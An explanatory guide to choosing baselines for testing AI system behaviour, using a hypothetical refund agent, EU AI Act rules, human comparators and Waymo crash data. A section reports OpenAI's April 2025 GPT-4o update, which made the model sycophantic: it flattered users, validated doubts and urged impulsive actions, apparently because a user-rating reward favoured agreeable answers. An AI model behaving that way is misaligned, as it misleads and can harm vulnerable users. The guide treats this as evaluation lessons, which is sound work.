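# Choosing a realistic baseline for testing how an AI system behaves

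## What a baseline is and what it is for

A baseline is a reference measurement of how an AI system behaves, together with a record of the conditions that produced it. People who run or oversee the system compare later measurements with it to decide whether the system has improved, worsened or stayed the same. This comparison is complicated because an AI system can give different answers to the same request, and its behaviour can shift when someone edits a line of its instructions.

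An imaginary retailer runs a customer-service agent, a program built around a language model, which is a network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The agent answers queries about orders and grants refunds under a written policy. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and requires the agent to send any claim above $200 to a human supervisor. The retailer measures the share of cases that the agent handles as the policy requires. In March, before release, the agent handles 368 of 400 test cases correctly, or 92%. In a second test in June, it handles 88% correctly, and the retailer has to decide whether anything is wrong.

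### The basic terms

The retailer's test is a behavioural evaluation, which judges a system by how it responds to inputs and does not inspect its internals. A tester asks the agent to refund a coat that arrived 45 days ago, then checks whether the agent declines. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, similarly excludes research into the inner workings of models. It defines AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating behavioural properties and social impact in order to inform decisions about use. Because evaluation is meant to inform decisions, a baseline is worth the effort only if somebody will act on a departure from it.

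The retailer is testing a system, which consists of a model (the trained network) together with its instructions, tools, memory, filters and settings. If a member of staff adds "be generous with loyal customers" to the agent's instructions, the system changes, perhaps enough to affect the refund figures, even though the model is the same. A developer's published score for the model alone therefore cannot serve as the baseline for the agent.

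Degradation is a worsening of measured behaviour relative to a baseline. It can appear over time, as in the fall from 92% to 88%, or under harder conditions, for instance if the agent handles 92% of neatly typed requests correctly but only 80% of requests full of misspellings.

External validity is the degree to which a test result holds in real use. For customer-facing applications, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends making the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty of the tasks resemble real use. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, tested voice agents from three providers on *𝜏³-Bench*, its set of simulated customer-service tasks. The agents completed 31–51% of tasks over clean audio, but only 26–38% once Sierra added realistic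 conditions such as accents, background noise, bad connections and callers who interrupt. A retailer that had recorded its baseline over clean audio would see that drop on the first day of real calls and could easily mistake it for a fault that arose after release.

Comparability is the degree to which two measurements differ only in the thing being compared. To compare the March agent with the June agent, the retailer should give both the same cases and score them by the same rules. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that scoring criteria and graders should always match, but that whether prompts and settings need to be identical depends on what the tester wants to learn. Comparability can conflict with external validity. If customers start asking about a new loyalty scheme in May, adding such requests to the June test makes it more realistic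 but harder to compare with March.

### Best performance and usual performance

A tester may want to know what a system can do at its best or what it usually does. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a capability and the second a propensity.

What an agent can do and what it does reliably can differ widely, even on a single request. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, imagine an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. Suppose that approval is correct, and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p* = 0.6. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, or about 99% for five attempts. The chance that all five succeed is *p*^*k*, or about 8%. The 99% figure is relevant to whether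 the agent can handle the request at all, the 60% to a customer who writes once, and the 8% to a manager worried about treating five customers alike. In tests of 15 models on two sets of tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it every time.

The right baseline depends on the question. Testers who want to know the best a model can do use elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools or settings to get its best performance. That suits a retailer deciding whether any agent could apply its policy, or a safety team asking what harm determined people could do with a model. When testers want to measure typical performance, the International Network's guide requires them to make sure that the result reflects how the model would perform in practice. Suppose the retailer's engineers had used long, expensive prompts to get a score of 97% in March,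 while the agent they released scored 92%. Comparing June's 88% with the 97% would show a fall of nine points, but the agent was already five points below 97% when it was released.

This mistake is easy to make because people use the same term for tests with different purposes. Burden and colleagues observe that developers and regulators use "capability evaluations" to mean checking whether a system is safe, while firms use it to mean checking whether a system can automate a task. Anyone judging another person's baseline therefore has to find out which question the test answered.

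More capability rarely hurts, but a behavioural tendency can be too weak or too strong. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) models the chance of success on a task as the product of two S-shaped curves, one rising as the tendency passes a lower limit and the other falling as it passes an upper limit, so success is likely only between the two limits. The researchers used prompts to push six families of language models towards one extreme or the other on traits such as risk aversion. Tendencies estimated from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on other tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted better than either alone. Because the researchers induced the tendencies on purpose, the experiment is better evidence that tendencies matter than of how large they are in an ordinary product.

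A refund agent has such a band. If it is too lenient, it pays claims that the policy forbids, and if it is too strict, it refuses customers who are owed money. Both errors lower the share of cases handled correctly. An agent that wrongly refuses 6% of cases and wrongly pays 2% handles 92% correctly, and so does one that wrongly refuses 2% and wrongly pays 6%, although the second may cost the retailer far more. The baseline should therefore record the two kinds of error separately.

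General scales of temperament are still too coarse for this job. Romero and colleagues wrote scoring guides for 28 tendencies and had a language model generate test questions for each. Every question had an intended range of levels at which a system should answer it correctly. A second language model rated 8,374 of the questions without seeing those ranges. Its ratings matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The retailer is better off judging cases by its own policy and counting the results, because the policy already defines the right answer.

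### A score and its conditions

The 92% is a baseline only if the retailer also records the configuration, the test cases, the grader and the date. The configuration is the exact version of the agent with its instructions, tools and settings. The test cases are the 400 requests and the order records that the agent could look up. The grader is the person, program or AI model that scored the responses, along with the rules it applied. Graders may differ on whether a reply that refuses a late refund but offers a voucher breaches policy.

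The current date can change the right answer. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a public results page for a test of airline customer-service agents, lists the faults that led its maintainers to drop tasks from the original set. One fault is that some tasks refer to past dates, which makes the requested action impossible. The retailer could have a similar problem. A test order with a delivery date of 1 March is inside the 30-day window when the retailer tests in mid-March and outside it in June. If the agent reads the current date and the answer key still lists a refund as correct, the agent will lose a mark in June for following the policy.

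### Where a difference between two scores comes from

The fall from 92% to 88% has four possible causes. The system may have changed, for instance through a new model version or a new instruction. The June inputs may have been harder. The grader may have become stricter. Or the four-point difference may be due to chance.

The airline test shows how far inputs and grading can move a score while the agents stay the same. Of the 50 tasks in the full set, 24 have known faults, including wrong answer keys, which affect grading, and ambiguous descriptions, which are a problem with the inputs. On Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, the page for the full set, the highest accuracy is 58.8%. With the faulty tasks removed, the highest is 83.1%, and the average of the thirteen agents on each page rises from about 44% to 62%. A firm that took its baseline from the full set and its next measurement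 from the clean one would mistake the effect of removing faulty tasks for progress. Sierra, which created the test, has since corrected expected actions and tightened the scoring in its airline, retail and telecom tasks, so a result from before those corrections is a poor baseline for later results.

Chance is harder to see because the records don't show it. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. They set the temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of words, to zero for models that allowed it. Outcomes still varied from run to run for reasons that had little to do with the task, such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on the server.

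Benchmarking means giving different systems the same standard test. Burden and colleagues explain that it rests on the principle that, under constant conditions, any difference in the responses comes from the systems themselves. For the retailer, constant conditions rule out the inputs and the grader as causes of a changed score, but not chance, which only repeated runs can measure. An unchanged score also does not prove that the agent is unchanged, because a June result of 92% could combine a worse agent with a more lenient grader. To separate these sources, the retailer has to vary one while holding the others constant, which is possible only if the March record is complete enough to reproduce the test.

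### A gap in current practice

Many organisations have no such record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap, meaning an area that is under-explored or gets too little attention. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and on three online workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme. The hosts did not record the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are close to verbatim.

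Participants asked "Were performance baselines established?" and what assumptions lay behind discussions of monitoring after release. They also called for "deviation thresholds", which set how far results can move from the baseline before triggering a review or a correction. The retailer might decide in March that a supervisor will review a sample of cases after a fall of three points. If it waits until June to set the threshold, the people choosing it will already know which number gives the result they want.

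The short entry on baselines rests on participants' remarks. It is good evidence that practitioners feel the lack of a method, but it cites no supporting paper and doesn't report how many people raised the matter, so how widespread the lack is remains poorly supported. Two neighbouring entries help explain it. In them, participants reported a shortage of test data with trustworthy answers and difficulty detecting when a system's performance has drifted.

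Guidance on testing AI systems in general is also new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 announcement of a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, an August 2026 draft, still invited comments on the definitions of testing and evaluation. Two reports can therefore use the same word for different measurements, and a careful reader checks the definitions before comparing the numbers.

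### The order of the work

NIST's draft guide on benchmarks covers setting objectives and choosing tests, then running the tests, then analyzing and reporting the results. Setting a baseline follows the same order in smaller steps. The retailer first describes the intended use: who will write to the agent, about what, in what proportions and within what limits. It then picks a comparator, such as the agent's earlier version, its human staff or its current practice without AI. Next it fixes the configuration, so that it tests the same agent customers will use, and draws the test cases from the use it has described. A team that starts with the cases because a public benchmark is available ends up defining the agent's intended use by what the benchmark covers. The retailer then takes the measurement, repeating it to learn how much the score varies by chance, records the result with its conditions,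 and finally makes the comparison with June.

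## Describing the intended use

A use specification describes the intended use in enough detail for a tester to derive test cases and pass marks from it. The retailer's managers begin with only one sentence, which says that the refund agent answers customers' questions about orders and grants refunds under company policy. Two competent testers could write very different tests from that sentence, one full of polite questions about parcels and the other full of arguments over late returns. The same agent would score well on the first and badly on the second.

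### From a purpose to something measurable

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends starting with the objective, then defining the construct, then checking validity.

The objective is the reason for testing. The retailer has to decide in March whether to release the agent, and later check whether the agent has become worse, so it needs a test it can repeat.

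The construct is the specific ability or concept the test should measure. "Good customer service" is too vague for two graders to agree on, but graders can check whether the agent "reaches the outcome that the written policy requires, given the order record". The Network also advises evaluators to record what they leave out and to measure the components of an ability separately. The retailer might leave out friendliness and score the agent's decision separately from its action, since an agent can correctly approve a refund and then refund the wrong item.

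Validity at this stage means construct validity, which is whether the test measures what it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice quiz on the refund policy would be easy to run, and the agent might get nearly all of it right. But it is harder to apply the policy when a customer insists that the parcel came a week later than the record shows. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, guidance that Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, similarly recommends testing a system that writes medical documentation with summaries of meetings between clinicians and patients over multiple-choice questions.

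The Network wrote its steps for automated tests of what models can do. They do not cover tests of agents or propensities, although the Network says that many of its practices also apply to agents. For a system that spends the company's money, the guidance from Singapore AISI fits better because it deals with complete applications in a particular setting. This guidance is practitioners' advice. The institute cites pilot projects but reports no comparison between teams that followed the steps and teams that did not.

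### What goes into the specification

Singapore AISI starts with risks. The evaluator asks what the system can do, how each ability can fail, which risks the safeguards don't cover, and how serious each failure would be. The answers determine how much testing each part of the system needs, and they depend heavily on the setting. For example, a general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. An agent with tools may process the wrong refund or report an action it hasn't taken.

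For the refund agent, the finished specification might look like this:

| Item | What the retailer writes | What the test then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Retail customers, some angry and a few dishonest | Polite, hostile and deceptive customers |
| Tasks | Order status 60%, ordinary returns 30%, disputed refunds 10% | A separate score for each task |
| Languages | English 85%, Spanish 15% | Cases in both, and graders who read both |
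| Session length | Usually under 6 messages, but over 20 in 5% of sessions | Some long conversations as well as single questions |
| Tools and permissions | Reads order records, pays refunds up to $200 | Working copies of both tools with the same limits |
| Human review | A supervisor decides claims above $200; nobody checks smaller refunds before payment | Claims just below and just above $200 |
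| Cost of each error | Wrong order status: a second message. Wrong refusal: a customer out of pocket. Wrong payment: up to $200 | A separate count of each kind of error |
| Never acceptable | Paying over $200 without a supervisor, showing a customer someone else's order, reporting a refund that the agent has not made | Cases that could provoke each failure |

Some entries matter mainly in combination. Nobody checks refunds below $200, so an error there costs money before anyone sees it. Claims of $150 therefore need more test cases than claims of $500, which the agent only has to pass on. If the retailer later has a supervisor approve every refund, the same error becomes much less serious, even though the agent's score is unchanged.

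Some combinations of categories can also be too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. If task, language and session length are independent of each other, a long dispute in Spanish makes up 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.05 of use, or 0.075%. A sample of 400 cases that matches real use would contain 0.3 such conversations on average. Singapore AISI recommends mapping all the categories first and then choosing cases from each, with deliberate attention to unusual cases where the risk is high. A later section covers how to draw those cases from real conversations.

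The entry for users should also cover how they phrase requests. The institute's guidance lists implicit and explicit requests, harmless and malicious ones, and different types of user. "Where is order 5512?" is an explicit request for an order's status, and "My daughter's birthday is tomorrow and nothing has come" is an implicit one. Engineers tend to write explicit requests when they make a test, so an agent that fails to recognise implicit ones can still do well on it.

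The right measure depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Both the Network and the Singapore institute use a hiring tool as an example. An employer that does not want to miss good candidates should look at recall, the share of suitable people whom the tool finds. One that wants a short, reliable list should look at precision, the share of people on the list who are suitable. For the refund agent, managers have to decide how bad a wrong refusal is compared with a wrong payment. If they leave this to the testers or put it off until the results are in, somebody will make the choice by accident.

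### Failures that an average cannot offset

Singapore AISI proposes two ways to set pass marks. One is to derive the mark from a comparator, such as the previous version of the system. The other is to identify failures that are unacceptable however well the system does overall, which the developer must fix and test again. For example, a retailer should not release an agent that reveals a stranger's address in one of 400 cases, even if it handles the other 399 correctly and so scores 99.75%.

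Finding no failures on such a test is weaker evidence than it looks. If *n* independent cases produce no failure, the highest failure rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For 60 cases, *p* is about 4.9%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 cases without a failure, and at that rate a retailer with 10,000 disputed refunds a year might still make 100 unauthorised payments. Where possible, a hard technical limit protects better than more testing. A payment system that rejects any refund above $200 that lacks a supervisor's code removes most of this risk, and the specification should then list the limit among the agent's permissions.

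### Weighting tasks by how often they occur

The usage mix is the share of real use that falls to each kind of task. Suppose the agent's scores in March differ by task as follows:

| Task | Share of use | Score (%) | Expected errors per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 60% | 98 | 12 |
| Ordinary returns | 30% | 92 | 24 |
| Disputed refunds | 10% | 70 | 30 |

With equal weights, the agent's overall score is (98 + 92 + 70) / 3 = 86.7%. Weighting the same scores by their share of use gives 0.6 × 98 + 0.3 × 92 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4%.

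Neither figure equals the 92% that the retailer recorded in March, because the 400 test cases had a different mix of requests. If the agent got 216 of 220 order-status cases right, 110 of 120 ordinary returns and 42 of 60 disputed refunds, its total would be 368, or 92%. Disputes would then make up 15% of the test but only 10% of use, which would pull the total below 93.4%. Any plain percentage of cases passed weights each type of request by its share of the test, even if nobody chose those shares.

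The usage-weighted score is the right summary for estimating what happens to customers. It gives the chance that the agent correctly handles a random request, so the retailer can expect 66 errors in every 1,000 requests. Equal weighting suits other purposes, such as comparing two agents' range of skill when each task matters equally, or scoring an agent when the retailer does not yet know its usage mix. Before release, the mix is often a guess, perhaps based on last year's calls to human staff, and the specification should record its source.

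How often a type of request occurs is still a poor measure of its importance. Disputes make up a tenth of use but account for 30 of the 66 expected errors. If an error costs the retailer $2 on order status, $20 on an ordinary return and $150 on a dispute, the expected losses per 1,000 requests are $24, $480 and $4,500. Disputes then cause about 90% of the losses, so a manager who wants to reduce losses should look at the score on disputes first.

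The retailer has to keep the separate scores whichever average it reports. If an update raises order status to 100% and ordinary returns to 95% but lowers disputed refunds from 70% to 50%, the usage-weighted score rises from 93.4% to 93.5%. Someone who stored only the average would record a slight improvement and miss the drop in disputed refunds. The average can also change when the agent doesn't. If disputes grow to 20% of use and order status shrinks to 50%, the original three scores give an average of 90.6%. If the retailer keeps both the separate scores and the usage shares, it can recalculate the March figure for any later mix.

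### What European rules require

For some systems, the description of intended use has legal force under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, describes "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, technical documents, and promotional and sales materials all count towards this. A firm that advertises an agent for "every kind of complaint" would therefore struggle to argue that it meant the agent only for complaints about parcels. The Act also defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider must state the purpose before it can establish performance in the legal sense.

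"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For a refund agent, this could include a customer typing in fake instructions from "head office", or a customer's AI assistant filing the same claim fifty times.

The rules on risk management use both definitions. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks that arise in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. They must also test the system before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act's list of definitions does not explain "probabilistic thresholds". A natural reading is a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as wrong payments in at most 2% of cases. The article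 sets no figures. Its main practical effect is that the provider has to choose its metrics, like a deviation threshold, before it sees the results.

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit among high-risk uses. A refund agent resembles none of these, so Article 9 probably does not apply to the retailer, and it does not yet apply to anyone else. In July 2026 the European Union adopted amendments that postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that these dates do not depend on when technical standards are ready. A retailer with European customers is already affected by another rule, which since 2 August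 2026 has given people the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. The specification should therefore list denying being an AI among the unacceptable behaviours.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which developers can build into many different products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* says that providers' duties apply from 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

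That chapter requires full model evaluations, but not lighter checks during development, to have external validity. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, defines this as calibration good enough for the results to be a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider may demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions, and how varied it is. The code also covers elicitation, or how hard testers should push a model. According to the Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), elicitation must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the provider expects people to use it.

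The wording lets a provider document a large gap between test and reality without closing it. Still, a written list of the gaps is useful and takes little effort, and the retailer can make one too. If its test customers never send photographs but one in eight real disputes includes a picture of a damaged item, a note in the specification will let later readers know that the dispute score doesn't cover those cases.

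### Systems with many uses, and uses that nobody planned

A general-purpose assistant has no single use to specify. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI system by its capability to serve a variety of purposes, and people who want code, translations or advice on a divorce can't all be described by one usage mix. The workable approach is to write a specification and keep a baseline for each major use. Frequency alone doesn't determine which uses are major. A use that makes up 2% of conversations deserves its own baseline if a bad answer could do serious harm. Public benchmarks can help at the beginning, but Singapore AISI warns that they rarely give comprehensive coverage or translate directly to deployment.

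People can also use narrower systems for work the makers never intended. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its Copilot assistant for filtering job applications, but an employee uses it to screen CVs. Under the AI Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. Microsoft could have an excellent baseline for drafting emails and summarising meetings, but the employer couldn't use it to judge whether Copilot treats applicants fairly.

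A prohibition in the terms of use is a weak reason for leaving something untested. The retailer should add to its specification the unintended requests it can foresee and the response it wants to each. For example, customers will ask whether a heater that smells of burning is safe to use, and the agent should probably tell them to unplug it, then call a human colleague. After release, the retailer should compare the specification with what customers actually ask and count the requests that fit no category. If their share grows from 2% to 10%, the March baseline covers less of the agent's work.

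### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT assistant, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

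The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In-house experts talked to the model, which the company calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, but also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage patterns with those of other users.

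The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned with tone and style. The hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. OpenAI had discussed the risk, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but OpenAI had not yet turned any of this work into a release test.

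OpenAI chose to rely on good numbers over the unease of a few testers. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Late that night, to limit the damage, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

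OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call". Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. This is the developer's own diagnosis, and neither account describes an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. But it suggests why the user trial gave no warning. The trial counted thumbs-up ratings, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people in the short term would do well in the trial.

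The company wrote that one of the biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. A specification of the intended use would have listed personal advice as a separate task with its own risks. Flattery is a nuisance to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but it can do real harm to someone who is angry with a relative and asks whether to cut off contact.

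OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in some cases to let interested users give feedback before release. Neither account gives a measure of how much more sycophantic the updated model was than its predecessor, and the release process had no baseline for measuring this.

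## Choosing what to compare the system with

The specification tells the retailer what to measure, but not which result would be good enough. For that the retailer needs a comparator, and the right one depends on the decision it faces. Suppose that in March it has these figures:

| Comparator | Score to beat | What the retailer wants to know | The agent, at 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed requirement, set by management | 95% | Is the agent good enough to release? | Fails |
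| Earlier version, from a January trial | 89% | Did the latest changes help? | Passes |
| Rival agent from another supplier | 94% | Which agent should we buy? | Fails |
| Simple method, a web form with fixed rules | 80% | Is a language model worth its cost? | Passes |
| Human staff | 90% | Can the agent take over the work? | Passes |
| Current practice, including the queue | 81% | Will customers be better off? | Passes |

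A manager who wants to release the agent could truthfully report that it beats human staff, while one who opposes the release could truthfully report that it misses the company's own standard. The retailer should therefore decide what to compare the agent with before seeing the scores, as it should when setting a deviation threshold.

A fixed requirement stays the same while everything else changes. It is also the only sensible comparator for failures that are never acceptable, such as leaking a customer's address, which is intolerable even if human staff do it too. But somebody has to choose the number. If the requirement is 95% and no available option reaches it, the staff stay in place at 90%, and customers get worse service than the agent would give them.

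The earlier version is the easiest comparator to use because the retailer can test both versions on the same cases with the same graders, which makes small changes visible. But this comparison doesn't show whether either version is good, and small losses can add up. If five updates each lower the agent's score by one point, it falls from 92% to 87% without any single drop being alarming. The retailer therefore also has to decide when a new version may replace the old one as the reference.

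A retailer deciding whether to buy a system would naturally compare it with a rival system. The retailer has to run its own tests on the rival, though, because a supplier's published score comes from the supplier's own test cases and settings.

Simple methods are easy to test and often score close to the AI system. The web form looks up the order, applies the 30-day rule, and refuses every disputed claim. If refusal is correct in 40 of the 60 disputed cases, the form scores 67% on them without using anything the customer wrote. The agent scores 70% on the same cases, and three percentage points seems a small gain from using a language model.

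Current practice is a broader baseline than human staff because it includes everything that happens to a customer today. If 10% of customers give up in the queue and staff handle 90% of the rest correctly, only 81% of customers get the right outcome. A retailer deciding whether to replace the present service can compare the agent with this figure, provided that it also counts customers who give up on the agent. If the present service is bad, an agent could beat this figure and still perform badly.

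### Who the humans should be

Human scores are a popular comparison, but many of them are weak. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 human baselines used in evaluations of foundation models, the large general models on which firms build products. *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models robustly, which undercuts the frequent claim that a model is "super-human". The team drew on research on measurement and AI evaluation to develop a framework for judging such baselines, and published it as a checklist for researchers who run human studies.

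Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, a developer with a human baseline should report how many people took part, their qualifications and how it recruited them. The developer should also describe the test conditions and the resources people could use, give their results, and report any differences between the human test and the AI test. A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models or the judgement of experts.

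The system's intended use has to guide the choice of people to compare it with, since even a complete report can describe the wrong people. The retailer wants to know whether the agent can do its staff's work, so it should test the staff who now handle refunds, with the usual range of experience. The agent would look good next to online workers who have never seen the policy and bad next to the lawyers who wrote it, although the lawyers' score is useful as an estimate of the best anyone could do.

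The same reasoning applies to working conditions. If staff normally spend six minutes on a case, they should have about six minutes in the test, with the order records, the written policy and a supervisor to consult. They should earn their normal wage, because a flat fee per case rewards haste and a bonus for each correct answer may make them more careful than usual. Testing one side under generous conditions and the other under realistic ones would compare best performance with usual performance. The number of participants also matters, because one person's habits can move the score by several points when there are only three.

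The human score needs the same breakdown by task as the agent's. Suppose the staff reached their 90% as follows:

| Task | Agent | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Order status | 216 of 220 (98%) | 200 of 220 (91%) |
| Ordinary returns | 110 of 120 (92%) | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| Disputed refunds | 42 of 60 (70%) | 52 of 60 (87%) |

The agent is more accurate overall because it is better at the most common task, which is also the one where mistakes cost least. But at the error costs given earlier, and with the real usage mix, the agent's mistakes cost about $5,000 per 1,000 requests and the staff's cost about $2,700, so the staff lose the retailer less money before wages are counted. The retailer might reasonably give the agent order status and returns and leave disputes to people.

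Past records rarely count staff errors in the same way as the agent's errors, although using them as the human baseline seems cheaper than running a new test. A staff mistake enters the records only if a customer complains, whereas the agent's log contains every decision. For a fair comparison, the retailer would have to give a sample of old staff decisions to the same graders.

### Matching human drivers to driverless taxis

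Researchers on driverless cars have worked on this problem for years. Waymo operates taxis without a human driver in several American cities, and the obvious baseline is the rate at which human drivers crash. In *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated human crash rates from police reports for areas where such taxis operate. They found that failing to control for region, road type and vehicle type can bias the result.

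Even within one county, some streets are more dangerous than others. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked what the human crash rate would have been if people had driven in the same places as Waymo's cars. They divided three counties into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. For each cell *s* they divided human crashes by human miles to get a rate λ*ₛ*, then averaged the rates using Waymo's miles *mₛ* as weights:

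adjusted human rate = Σ(*mₛ* × λ*ₛ*) / Σ*mₛ*

The arithmetic is the same as for the retailer's usage-weighted score. If people in a city crash 4 times per million miles in the suburbs and 10 times in the centre, and do 70% of their driving in the suburbs and the rest in the centre, their overall rate is 5.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs should be compared with a human rate of 8.2.

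The real adjustment was about as large in San Francisco. It raised the human rate of police-reported crashes there from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles, or by 38%. It raised the rate from 4.31 to 4.91 in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, and by 21% in Los Angeles. A separate adjustment for time of day raised the San Francisco rate by 7%, because Waymo drives more in the evening and at night. Chen and colleagues could not combine the two adjustments because the data on human mileage did not record place and time together.

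All five researchers worked for Waymo, and a higher human rate makes Waymo look better. But the method does not always favour the company. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and at that stage the adjustment lowered the human rate.

Reporting rules make an even larger difference. Until June 2025, a federal order required operators of automated cars to report any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers failed to report more than half of their crashes to the police in 2019. To make the two comparable, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the operators' reports for *Rise of the machines*. They asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name. They answered "yes" or "maybe"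 for only 22% of 736 crashes.

On that count, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Counting all 372 of their crashes on public roads would have raised the rate to about 7.4, 83% higher than the human rate. Teoh and colleagues had to use judgement when reading the reports, but they counted every uncertain case against Waymo.

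The area covered by the human baseline also matters. The San Francisco comparison used human crashes from the whole urban region, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco County. The human rate was 2.40, and Waymo's rate of 1.56 was 35% lower. Against the county rates from Chen and colleagues, Waymo's rate would be 73% lower before adjusting for place and 81% lower after. This comparison is rough because the studies cover different years and vehicles, but most of the difference between these percentages comes from the choice of human drivers.

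Mismatched units can also make a comparison misleading. Waymo gives the national figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so the second figure is the right one to compare it with. Using the first would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

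By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the adjusted human rate of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction is 95%. The human rate for injury crashes includes a correction for the estimated 32% that people don't report. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

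### Objections to the human average

The average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and reckless ones, so a system that beats it is beating what Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* calls "a benchmark that includes the worst". Waymo also compares its cars with an imagined driver who is always sober and attentive, but it has no crash rate for such a driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

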